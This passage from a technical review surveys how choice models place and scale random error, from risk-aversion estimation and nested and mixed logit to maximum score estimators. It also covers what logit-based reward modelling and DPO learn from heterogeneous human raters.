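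They also compared the two models on how subjects traded money now against money later. The same theoretical problem arises there, but the lowest turning point in this experiment was a discount rate of 425% a year, far above any plausible value. As the theory predicts, the two models gave similar estimates of the discount rate, 27% and 26%. Apesteguia and Ballester add that their results may matter for dynamic discrete choice models, such as Rust's 1987 model, since some of these also add errors to expected utilities or discounted payoffs.

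In their 2015 abstract, Apesteguia and Ballester say that standard assessments of risk aversion "may be severely biased". In the abstract of the published 2018 version, they say only that the standard models "could yield biased estimations".

### Replies from defenders of random utility

Conte and Hey (2018) respond to the published article in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, using its overall estimates of 0.66 and 0.75. They object that a lower estimate isn't necessarily biased, because nobody knows how risk averse the Danish subjects were. The two estimates also measure different things, since one is a fixed level of risk aversion and the other is the average of a fluctuating level.

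To test whether the standard model, which adds error to utility, can recover the truth, they simulated 1,000 data sets from each of the two fitted models and estimated both models on all of them. Each model recovered the true parameters almost exactly from data simulated with that same model. When risk aversion fluctuated around 0.75, the standard model gave an average estimate of 0.68. When the error was in utility and risk aversion was 0.66, the random parameter model gave 0.70. So the standard model is usable with a varied set of gambles and an estimated scale, even though it has trouble with a single gamble. But the simulations also support the view that the place of the error matters, because misplacing it biased the estimate in both cases. The bias was about twice as large when the analyst wrongly added the error to utility.

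Conte and Hey also argue that the turning point is a property of CRRA preferences, which the standard model correctly reflects and the random parameter model does not capture. This is less convincing, since the utility difference shrinks at high ω only because of the unit the CRRA formula happens to use. Keffert and Schweizer (2024) point out in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that multiplying utility by a function of ω can change how the differences behave at high risk aversion without changing any preference.

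Random parameter models also have problems. They rule out any choice that is worse at every level of risk aversion, such as taking the smaller sum over the £50, so analysts have to add a tremble to account for people who make such choices. In the Danish data, the estimated tremble reversed about 5% of choices. If a person always takes the safe option, the estimate of her risk aversion is infinite, and Conte and Hey ask whether that is any less misleading than 0.75. The models are also harder to estimate when several preference parameters fluctuate at once, because the analyst must find the set of parameter combinations at which the person would choose each option and then calculate that set's probability.

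Keffert and Schweizer accept the case against adding errors to expected utility but think the critics ask too much of a replacement. Suppose one gamble pays £10 or £100 with equal probability, and a second replaces the £100 with an even chance of £90 or £110. Every risk-averse person prefers the first. But an extremely risk-averse person thinks almost only about the worst outcome, which is £10 in both, so she hardly cares which she gets. The amount of money it would take to make someone indifferent between the gambles is largest at moderate levels of risk aversion. If people make more mistakes when less is at stake for them, the extremely risk-averse person should choose the second gamble fairly often, but a random parameter model predicts that she almost never will.

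Keffert and Schweizer therefore require greater risk aversion to lower the chance of a risky choice only when it also strengthens the preference for the safer option, measured in money. They propose adding the error to this monetary measure. In the example of $5 or the gamble, the sure sum is worth $3.07 more than the gamble when ω is 0.75 and $3.89 more when ω is 2. With an error scale of $1, the chance of gambling falls from 4% to 2%. The approach also covers the most common lists of gambles in experiments. With CARA utility, it means converting each gamble into the sure sum the person considers equally good and adding the error to that sum.

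The estimates of risk aversion for individual Danish subjects depended heavily on the size of the error. When the error was added to expected utility and all subjects shared one error scale, the estimates were compressed into a narrow range. When each subject had her own scale, most estimates agreed with those from the random parameter model and from the model that adds error to certainty equivalents. Sharing one scale did little harm in the certainty-equivalent model under CRRA utility, although that model also has turning points. Certainty equivalents are sums of money, which, unlike units of CRRA utility, have roughly the same size for cautious and bold people.

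Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, reach a similar position. They still hold that turning points do no harm if the utility differences in all tasks change by a common factor, because an estimated scale absorbs the change. But if groups of tasks have different effective scales, imposing a single error scale can distort the estimates. In their simulations, a simple form of variation in the scale between tasks made the estimates stable again. The two sides still disagree about where the error belongs, but both now have evidence that a single fixed scale is risky.

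### When the size of the error varies

Unequal errors do much less damage in ordinary regression than in a choice model. If a traveller states how much more she would pay for the train than for the car, and her errors average zero, then the average of many answers is right however large the errors are. In a choice model, the size of the errors affects the average itself, because it determines how often she picks the better option.

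Ignoring a difference in scale halved one of the estimates in the example of code and poems. It can also reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the train is worth 1 unit more than the car to a traveller on short journeys and 2 units more on long ones, but the scale of her error is 1 on short journeys and 3 on long ones. She takes the train on 73% of short journeys and 66% of long ones. A logit model with a constant scale of 1 estimates the train's advantage at 1 on short journeys and 0.67 on long ones. The analyst will conclude that the train's advantage shrinks with distance, when it actually grows. In 1985 the economists Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches showed that ignoring heteroskedastic error in a probit model makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning they can converge to the wrong values.

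A common remedy is to model the scale as well as the value. The heteroskedastic logit model replaces σ with exp(γ·z), where z contains features that might make a choice harder, such as journey length or the number of attributes to compare. The coefficients γ measure how each feature changes the noise. But because choices depend only on the ratio of value to scale, the analyst can learn how journey length affects the scale only by restricting how it affects the value of the train.

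Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, who work on choice models in marketing, worked out the consequences for comparisons between groups in 1993. A logit coefficient is a taste divided by the scale of the noise, so a smaller coefficient in one group can mean weaker tastes or noisier choices. Suppose that experts' choices between answers give weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, while crowd workers' choices give 1 and 0.5. The experts may care twice as much about both, or the two groups may have identical tastes and the crowd workers twice the noise. If the crowd workers' weights were 1 and 1 instead, a difference in scale alone could not explain the gap, because changing the scale multiplies all the coefficients by the same number.

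Swait and Louviere turned this into a test. The analyst first fits both groups with the same tastes and a free ratio of scales, and checks whether this fits nearly as well as two separate sets of tastes. Only if it does is there any point in asking whether the scales differ. Passing the test shows that a difference in scale is enough to explain the data. It can't rule out that crowd workers really do care half as much about both qualities. (Differences in taste between individuals raise further problems.)

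### A separate scale for each prompt

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, from September 2026, brings heteroskedastic error into the training of language models. Standard DPO uses the same noise scale for every prompt, although raters may well be less certain about some prompts than others. The new method learns a scale for each prompt and also uses the raters' statements of how strongly they preferred the better response. Its main version replaces the DPO loss with

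−log F((d − k) / q)

where d is the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response, k is the stated strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, and q is the scale for the prompt. Training tries to raise d above k whatever the value of q, but it pushes harder when q is small. When d equals k, the slope of the loss is 1/(2q), so a prompt with a scale of 2 has a quarter of the influence of one with a scale of 0.5.

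Most prompts in the training data come with only one pair of responses, which is too little to estimate a separate scale. The method therefore pools information across prompts:

1. It divides the prompts into five groups and trains five provisional models, each on four of the groups.
2. Each provisional model computes d for the prompts it did not see in training.
3. A small neural network learns to predict q from the prompt by minimising the loss above. It can choose values between 0.5 and 2, with a penalty for moving away from 1.
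4. The scales are then frozen, and the final model trains with them.

The stated strengths could in principle allow value and scale to be estimated separately, because they are known quantities in units of reward. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each time with strength 1. The reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Let s = (d − k)/q, the number inside F. Adding the values of s for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −(1 + 1 − 1)/q, or −1/q. If the result is −0.5, then q must be 2. If the strengths were instead 1, 1 and 2, they would cancel too, and q could take any value.

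The paper's identification theorem extends this to any set of comparisons for one prompt. The values of s determine the scale and all the reward gaps if and only if the strengths cannot be written as differences between numbers attached to the responses. In the two training data sets, this condition held for none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and for 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3. The theorem also assumes that the values of s are known, while real raters supply only a choice and a label. It therefore shows what kind of data would reveal the scale, but it can't justify the scales that the method learned.

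The method still improved the trained models. Its best version also divides each response's log probability ratio by the response's length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a separate reward model as the judge, this version beat standard DPO on 65% of 800 test prompts. Much of that gain came with the learned scales. With all scales fixed at one, the same version beat DPO on 57% of prompts, and in a direct comparison the learned-scale version beat the fixed-scale version 58% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 61%).

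Without the division by length, the case for the learned scales is weaker. The scales, which had been fitted on a smaller model, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against DPO only from 55% to 56%. For a 1-billion-parameter model, they raised it from 51% to 56%. All these results come from a single random seed.

Better answers also don't show that the network has learned how uncertain the raters were, and the paper states that it does not equate the fitted scale with annotation noise. The network learns only from the difference between d and k in the provisional models, raising the scale when d is below k and lowering it when d is above. A prompt may therefore get a large scale because raters found it ambiguous or because the provisional model performed poorly on it. The paper proves that differences in the variability of response length alone can produce different scales for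 two prompts, which is one reason for dividing by length. It also gives an example in which two prompts have the same excess but equal scales are still not the best fit, so variation in the fitted scales is not in itself evidence that the noise varies.

The strength labels do contain information about how reliable a judgement is. In part of HelpSteer3, the paper found that when all but one of a pair's raters agreed on the better response, the remaining rater agreed with them 96% of the time if their preference was weak and every time if it was stronger. But a strong preference could reflect a large gap in value or little noise, and we can't tell which from the rates of agreement.

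## The view that differences between people must be modelled

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. A logit model fitted to their pooled choices treats the 40% as noise around one shared ranking. But if the same people would choose the long answer again tomorrow, the raters disagree and nobody has made an error. Economists who take this view argue that much of the apparent error in pooled data is stable disagreement. A model that does not separate the two can predict badly when the options change, and it can combine people's preferences incorrectly.

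### Red buses and blue buses

Half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical apart from its paint. Since nobody chooses transport by colour, half the commuters should still drive, with a quarter on each bus.

The logit model instead predicts that the car loses share when the red bus arrives, as *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) shows. If the odds of car against blue bus were r to 1 before, IIA keeps them at r to 1 afterwards. The two buses are equally popular, so the car's share becomes r/(r + 2) and each bus's share 1/(r + 2). With r = 1, the car's share falls from a half to a third, which means that one driver in three switches to the bus when the only change is a second bus in a different colour. Betancourt adds that such a fall would be reasonable if the extra bus cut waiting times or freed up seats.

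A similar problem can arise even when people only compare pairs. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* attribute to the economist Gérard Debreu an example in which people choose a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris half the time, and always choose Paris plus one dollar over Paris alone. A logit model multiplies odds, so it would predict that people almost always choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome. But they would still split about evenly, because a dollar changes hardly anyone's mind about which city to visit.

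Both failures come from the assumption that errors are independent. A commuter's error term for the blue bus contains everything the analyst can't see that affects how she values it, such as how far she lives from the stop. All of these factors apply equally to the red bus, but the logit model draws a separate error for it, so every driver gets a second chance to draw a high value for taking a bus.

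### Nested and mixed logit

Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, uses the bus example to introduce a model that relaxes the independence assumption. In nested logit, the analyst sorts the options into groups, called nests, and lets errors within a nest be correlated. A parameter τ between 0 and 1 measures how independent those errors are. The value of a nest is

W = τ log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. The probability of choosing something from a given nest follows the logit formula applied to the values of W, and the choice within the nest follows a logit formula with scale τ. If the car and both buses have v = 0, the bus nest has a value of τ log 2 and the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^τ). That is a third when τ is 1, which is the plain logit answer, 41% when τ is 0.5, and close to a half when τ is near zero.

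Nested logit requires the analyst to know the groups in advance, and IIA still holds inside each group. Grouping the options is manageable for cars and buses, but it is much less clear how to group all the possible answers to a question about history.

Mixed logit drops the groups and models the people instead. Each person follows a logit model with her own tastes, and the model averages over the population:

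P(i) = ∫ [exp(a·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a·xⱼ)] dG(a)

Here xᵢ represents the features of option i, a is a person's tastes, and G is the distribution of tastes. If half the commuters value the car 5 units above any bus and the other half value any bus 5 units above the car, the car's share is 50% with one bus and 49.5% with two. IIA holds for each commuter but fails for the town, because the new bus draws almost all its riders from the existing bus.

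*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) dates the model to two papers from 1980. The integral usually has no closed form, so analysts estimate the model by simulation. They draw many sets of tastes from a trial version of G, compute the logit probabilities for each, average them, and adjust G until the averages fit the observed choices. When G contains only a few types of people, economists call the model a latent class model.

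### How flexible mixed logit is

McFadden and Train proved that mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem requires that utility is a continuous function of the characteristics of the options and the people, that these characteristics are bounded, and that exact ties have zero probability.

The proof approximates each person's true utility by a polynomial in the observed characteristics, with coefficients that vary across people, and then adds Gumbel errors small enough to change almost no choices. All the flexibility therefore comes from the variation in tastes. McFadden and Train note that other error distributions would also work in that step, although most are harder to compute with, so the theorem is not evidence that people's mistakes follow a Gumbel distribution. A good fit is also weak evidence that people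 differ in the way the model describes, because a flexible enough mixture can reproduce the effects of other sources of randomness.

They acknowledge two limitations. First, the theorem gives no practical guidance on which family of taste distributions to use or how many polynomial terms are enough, although they cite simulations in which fairly simple mixtures captured quite complex differences. Second, even if a good approximation exists, the data may not be sufficient to identify it.

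*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026), a draft from August, shows that for a fixed list of options, a mixed logit model can match every possible pattern of rankings across all choice sets only if the options' features are affinely independent. In general, the number of features must be at least the number of options minus one, but many applied papers use far fewer.

Suppose people compare summaries of 100, 200 and 300 words, and each person's utility for a summary is her own coefficient times its length, plus a bonus for that summary that is the same for everyone, plus a random part. Apart from the random part, the gap between the utility of the 200-word summary and the average utility of the other two is the same for every person. The model therefore cannot represent a population in which some people like the 200-word summary best and others like it least. Adding squared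 length as a second feature, also with its own coefficient for each person, fixes this.

The draft also uses data on DVD sales with four products and two features, one fewer than required. A linear mixed logit model could not produce half of the 24 possible rankings, or much switching between products 1 and 3. In the paper's hypothetical example, a shop must drop product 1 or product 2. Buyers of product 1 would switch to product 3, which has the highest margin, while buyers of product 2 would leave and buy nothing. The shop should drop product 1, but the model can't predict the switch to product 3, so it may recommend dropping product 2.

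### Near-duplicates in reward modelling

Language models often produce near-duplicates because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that these near-duplicates can make a reward model prefer the less popular kind of answer.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer informative answers, which GPT-4 tends to give, and 30% prefer concise ones, which GPT-3.5 tends to give. Each query shows three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer. Raters who want information don't care which of the three they get, so each GPT-4 answer wins 23.3% of the time and the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%. To reproduce these shares, a logit model must score the GPT-3.5 answer higher by log(0.30/0.233), or 0.25. With one answer of each kind and the same raters, it would score the GPT-4 answer higher by 0.85. With two GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, each GPT-4 answer would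 win 35% of the time, so the model would still correctly rank the GPT-4 answers higher.

To test this, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the raters and was told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. One training set had 800 queries, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The other had 800 queries, each with three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets. On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The one trained on sets of four picked the preferred answer less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

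The experiment used simulated raters, one prompt and a mixture of answers chosen to bring out the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A theorem in the same paper gives a better idea of when to expect it. There are two styles of answer, raters care only about style, and the answers in each query come from the model that is about to be trained. If that model produces the majority's preferred style with probability ζ and each query shows n answers, training favours the minority's style whenever the majority is smaller than

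(ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

With ζ = 0.8 and four answers per query, this threshold is 66%. A style that 60% of people prefer would lose because the model already produces it so often that answers in that style split the vote. With two answers per query, the threshold is exactly 50% for any ζ, so the majority's style always wins.

Pairwise queries therefore largely hide the flaw, and reward models usually learn from pairs. Xu and colleagues point out that larger sets of options are common elsewhere, for example when a customer service agent sends one of several replies suggested by a language model.

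Some training methods can go wrong even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning aims to produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it, and it uses the language model's log probability of a response as the reward. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of people prefer a style with 10 possible messages, and 40% prefer a style with 100. To match the pairwise choices, the trained model must make each message in the first style 1.5 times as likely as each message in the second. The second style has ten times as many messages, so the majority's style appears only 13% of the time. Longer messages have more paraphrases, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers.

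### What one logit model learns from many raters

Paired comparisons also don't determine whose preferences the reward model represents when raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a sufficiently flexible logit model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one.

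The result follows because a fitted logit model correctly predicts the number of wins each option has in the data. Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. It measures how many people prefer a response, which is only loosely related to how much they prefer it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly harms the students who need the grant. Because of the link to voting, raters may also be able to gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

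Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. They tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A wide distribution showed where the two aims conflicted. Penalising responses with wide distributions made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

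Borda count also depends on which responses the developer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extended the theorem to DPO and gave an example with two equally common types of people. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value and beats the first 50.2% of the time. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% therefore makes DPO rank the first above the second. More data would not correct this, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

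In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of person loves long summaries, a second loves short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value (1, compared with 1.33 for each of the others), but they beat either alternative 50.3% of the time, so they rank first. Shirali and colleagues found similar patterns in answers from 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric car. The Borda winner was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a different answer had the highest average value. Shifting a fifth of the sampled alternatives changed the Borda winner. Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and the values behind it are estimates from a logit-type model.

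### Strong preferences count for less

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, worked out who loses influence when a logit model pools different people. They assume that the differences in features between two responses are normally distributed and that each rater follows a logit model with coefficients β and a scale of one. The fitted coefficients are then proportional to

E[w(β) · β]

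where the average is over raters and w(β) is the average variance of a rater's answers. A rater whose answers are easy to predict has a low variance and so gets a low weight. For a single rater, normal features guarantee the right direction even with the wrong curve, as Li and Duan showed, but this result shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to a mixed population.

If half the raters care only about accuracy, with a coefficient of 1, and half care only about brevity, with a coefficient of 4, the average coefficient on brevity is four times that on accuracy. When the feature differences are independent standard normal variables, the weights are 0.207 for the raters who care about accuracy and 0.091 for those who care about brevity. The logit model's coefficient on brevity is therefore only 1.8 times its coefficient on accuracy.

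People with very strong preferences still influence the estimate, but only up to a limit. As their preferences get stronger, their weight goes to zero only about as fast as one over the strength of those preferences, so the product of weight and strength levels off. In this example, the estimated importance of brevity can never exceed 1.93 times that of accuracy, however much the second half care about brevity. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that such people are ignored in the limit.

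Whether this is a bias depends on why some raters answer more consistently than others. As with the experts and the crowd workers, a rater who always picks the briefer answer may care a lot about brevity, or she may care moderately and read carefully. If raters differ mainly in how carefully they read, there is no reason to treat the consistent ones as caring more, and the "average utility" that the logit model fails to recover is the wrong quantity to estimate.

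### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the logit loss with a count of the pairs that the reward function puts in the same order as the rater did. Their sign estimator chooses the reward function with the highest count, an idea close to Charles Manski's maximum score estimator. The sign estimator doesn't require a record of who gave which answer.

The method works if utilities are distributed symmetrically around their average. For any two responses, let t be the average value of the first minus that of the second, and let g(t) be the share of raters who choose the first. If t is zero, symmetry means that for every rater who leans towards the first response, another leans equally far towards the second, so g(0) is a half. Since g rises with t, a majority chooses the first response exactly when its average value is higher. Maximising agreement with the raters therefore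 recovers the order of the averages. Mixed logit models with normally distributed tastes, the standard kind in economics, satisfy this symmetry condition.

The ordinary logit loss can fail even under symmetry. In a counterexample from the paper, half the population has coefficients of 2 and −1 on two features and the other half has coefficients of 0 and 1. The average coefficient on the second feature is zero, but a logit model gives that feature about 0.23 times the weight of the first, because the half that dislikes it has stronger preferences overall and so has less influence on the estimate.

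The sign estimator recovers only the order of the averages or, when utility is linear in the features, the direction of the average coefficients. Its error shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen during training.

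Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 "digital twins", or simulated people. For each twin, a language model read a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions and estimated how likely that person would be to prefer one chatbot response to another. Aouad and colleagues fitted a utility function to each twin, using 43,834 pairs of responses, and treated the average of these functions as the truth. They then generated choices and compared the logit loss with the sign estimator. The angle between the estimated and true average coefficients was 63° with the logit loss and 41° with the sign estimator. The estimated and true averages differed on which response was better in about 12% of pairs with the logit loss and 8% with the sign estimator. When they multiplied the variance between twins by 12, these figures were 18% and 11%.

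The simulated population did not have to satisfy the symmetry condition, so the gain does not depend on symmetry holding exactly. But the "truth" came from logit models with a scale of one for every twin, and language models may not reproduce the range of opinion among real people. On average, two twins' probabilities of preferring a response differed by only 10 percentage points.

### When a minority has much more at stake

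A simple example shows how much the symmetry condition matters. Aouad and colleagues describe two types of user who choose between a new option and an existing one worth zero. If 70% of users would gain 1 from the new option and 30% would lose 3, the average effect is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the population is better off without it. Users who would gain choose the new option 73% of the time and users who would lose choose it 5% of the time, so it is chosen 52.6% of the time overall. A logit model therefore gives it a positive score of 0.10.

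Aouad and colleagues use examples of this type to criticise the logit loss, but the sign estimator makes the same mistake, because it also chooses the option that 52.6% of people prefer. Preferences are not symmetric here, since most people are slightly above the average and a minority are far below it. If the minority's loss were 100 instead of 3, the average effect would be −29.3 and both methods would still choose the new option. The Pell Grant example also has a small gain for many people and a large loss for a few, and a developer would most want to get the average right in such cases.

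No other analysis of the same data would reliably solve the problem. If every user gained 0.10 from the new option, 52.6% of choices would still favour it, but the average effect would be positive. Shirali and colleagues prove that average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons. Aouad and colleagues credit the same conclusion to a 2025 paper by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang on the "distortion" of alignment methods. Distortion, a term from social choice theory, is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. According to Aouad and colleagues, the best known methods keep this ratio below a constant. A developer can therefore limit the worst-case damage but can't guarantee the best average outcome without assumptions such as symmetry.

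One response is to aim for something other than the average, such as the welfare of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues show that this makes matters worse. Choices don't determine the zero point of anyone's utility, so we can't tell from them which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and the equal-weighted average is the natural one to use.

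### What repeated answers add

McFadden's point that choice frequencies can't separate fluctuation within people from differences between them applies when each person answers only once. A second answer from the same person helps to separate them. Imagine asking each user the question about the new option twice, with a fresh error each time. If everyone gains 0.10, the two answers will match 50% of the time. If 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 3, they will match 70% of the time, because the people who would lose 3 nearly always refuse. The two populations looked identical in the anonymous data, and now they don't. (People who remember their first answer would spoil the comparison, so in practice it is better to ask related questions.)

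Economists use panel data, which follow the same people over several choices, to separate persistent tastes from independent errors. As McFadden and Train describe, mixed logit extends to this case by multiplying the logit probabilities of all of a person's choices before averaging over tastes. Persistent tastes make a person's choices correlated, while independent errors do not.

For language models, Shirali and colleagues show that even a little of this information is useful. If each comparison comes with one other comparison by the same rater, a developer can add a correction to DPO that brings it closer to the average reward. If every type of rater answers every comparison, they can construct a loss that converges to the best policy for the average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no loss that trains the language model directly can use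 the other comparisons and still converge to that policy. A developer who wants to use all the data must train separate reward models for different raters and average them, which requires more training and storage.

Separate models also need enough data from each rater. In a simulation by Aouad and colleagues, each rater made five comparisons. An alternative method used the raters' identities to sort them into segments, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each segment. With two segments, it estimated the average better than the pooled logit model did, but its estimates got worse with three or five. The sign estimator, which ignored the identities, gave the best estimate of all.

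## The view that the error distribution should be left unspecified

Analysts never see the errors in people's choices, and they rarely have a theory that predicts the shape of the error distribution. Horowitz and Savin (2001), in *Binary Response Models*, therefore call it "restrictive and unrealistic" to assume that the analyst knows the functional form of a choice model. Semiparametric methods instead keep a formula for value but leave the error distribution unspecified. Some assume only that errors favour neither option. Others assume that one link function applies to every choice and estimate its shape from the data.

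### Maximum score

Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, introduced a method that assumes very little about the errors. Let x again be the differences in features between two options and β·x the gap in value. A person picks the first option when β·x + ε is positive, where ε is the difference between her two errors. The method assumes that ε has a median of zero whatever the features are. An error is then as likely to push her towards the first option as towards the second, so she picks the better option more than half the time. The analyst looks for coefficients that match these majorities:

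1. Take candidate coefficients b and compute b·x for every comparison.
2. Predict the first option where b·x is positive and the second where it is negative.
3. Count the correct predictions. This count is the score.
4. Search for the b with the highest score. Doubling b changes no prediction, so the analyst fixes its length at one.

The size of the errors can vary between comparisons in any way. Larger errors move the choice probability closer to a half but never past it, so the estimate isn't biased if raters judge poems less reliably than code. *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) extends the method to rankings of several options and also lets the error scale differ freely between people.

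The following data show how maximum score and logit can disagree. Travellers choose between train and car for journeys of three lengths.

| Journey | Travellers | Took the train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 100 | 90 |
| 3 hours | 100 | 60 |

Suppose the analyst assumes that the train's advantage over the car changes by the same amount with each extra hour. A logit model estimates that the advantage falls by 0.52 per hour. Maximum score chooses the rule that predicts the most choices correctly. Here that rule predicts the car for one-hour journeys and the train for longer ones, and it is right for 158 of the 210 travellers. No rule in which the advantage falls with journey time is right for more than 152. Maximum score therefore implies that the advantage grows with journey time and crosses zero between one and two hours.

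If the error scale is constant, only a fall in the train's value can explain why its share drops from 90% to 60%. Maximum score also allows for the possibility that people still prefer the train on three-hour journeys but choose much more erratically. The logit model also fits the one-hour journeys very badly, predicting that 85% of those travellers take the train, but there are only ten of them. With 40 one-hour travellers and the same percentages, the logit model's estimated slope would turn positive, while the maximum score estimate would stay the same.

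Maximum score could still be wrong here, because the data would look the same if the error scale were constant and the train's advantage peaked at two hours. In that case, assuming a straight line would mislead both analysts. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) instead assume Gumbel errors and let the utility of money follow any increasing, concave curve with a bounded slope.

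Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, found the same reversal in simulations. The true gap in value was 1 + z, where z was a normally distributed feature, so the true slope was 1. In one design, the error scale grew exponentially with z, and when z averaged 1, the logit model converged to a negative slope. In the two designs where the scale varied most, logit's root mean square error was 1.1 to 9.4 times that of maximum score. When the scale was constant or varied mildly, maximum score's error was 1.2 to 3.8 times that of logit.

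Manski and Thompson also tried errors that were not logistic but had a constant scale. These did little harm to the logit estimates, and they concluded that a researcher who is confident of a constant scale need not worry much about the shape. This weakens the case for relaxing only the shape of the link. But their simulations used only one feature, which was always normally distributed, and a few mild alternatives to the logistic curve.

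### Slow convergence and how to speed it up

Only nearly tied comparisons inform the maximum score estimate, because a small change in b alters no other predictions. If the estimate is off by a small amount δ, its predictions differ from the best ones on a share of comparisons proportional to δ. In those comparisons the true choice probability is within about δ of a half, so the expected loss of score is about δ². With n comparisons, the random variation in the difference in scores is about √(δ/n). The loss can be distinguished from this variation only when δ² is larger than √(δ/n), or when δ is larger than about n^(−1/3).

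This is the same cube-root rate as the sign estimator's. Kim and Pollard proved it for maximum score in 1990 and showed that the estimates do not follow a normal distribution even in large samples. Liu, Liu and colleagues add in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (2026) that the ordinary bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by re-estimating the model on resampled data, is also invalid here.

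In preference data, one rater often judges many questions and several raters judge the same question. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) proves that such overlap can make the large-sample distribution normal. But with two overlapping dimensions, such as raters and questions, the cube-root limit can return if the dimensions' separate contributions to the score vanish.

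Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced the all-or-nothing count with a smooth S-shaped curve in b·x that gets steeper as the sample grows, so near-ties count partly for each side. The estimation error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), and almost as fast as the usual n^(−1/2) if the choice probabilities are smooth enough. No method can converge faster under the same assumptions, which still allow the error scale to vary in unknown ways. The estimates are also normally distributed in large samples, so analysts can compute standard errors.

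Liu and colleagues reach the full n^(−1/2) rate by replacing the count with a smooth concave function, such as the negative of the logistic loss. To do so, they have to assume that choice probabilities depend on the features only through β·x, and that the features satisfy the condition under which a logit model recovers the right direction even when its link function is wrong.

### One link of unknown shape

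In a single-index model, the choice probability is G(β·x), where G is an unknown curve, so the features affect the choice only through the index β·x. The model holds if the errors have the same distribution in every comparison. This is a stronger assumption than a zero median, but it makes comparisons far from a tie informative, because the choice probabilities for all comparisons lie on the same curve.

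Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, maximises the likelihood over both the coefficients and every possible distribution function. For each candidate b, the analyst sorts the comparisons by b·x and finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed choices most likely. Suppose the sorted comparisons fall into four equal groups, in which people chose the first option 20%, 50%, 40% and 90% of the time. The share falls between the second and third groups, but the curve cannot, so the best curve assigns both groups 45%. The analyst then compares candidates by the likelihood each achieves with its own best curve (profiling). With enough data, this method recovers both the coefficients (up to scale) and the curve.

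Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, estimate the curve by local averaging. For each candidate b, the analyst predicts each choice from the choices in other comparisons with similar values of b·x, then uses this prediction in the likelihood in place of the logit model's logistic curve. The estimates converge at the usual n^(−1/2) rate and reach the efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance possible for well-behaved estimators that do not assume an error distribution. Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*, derives such bounds.

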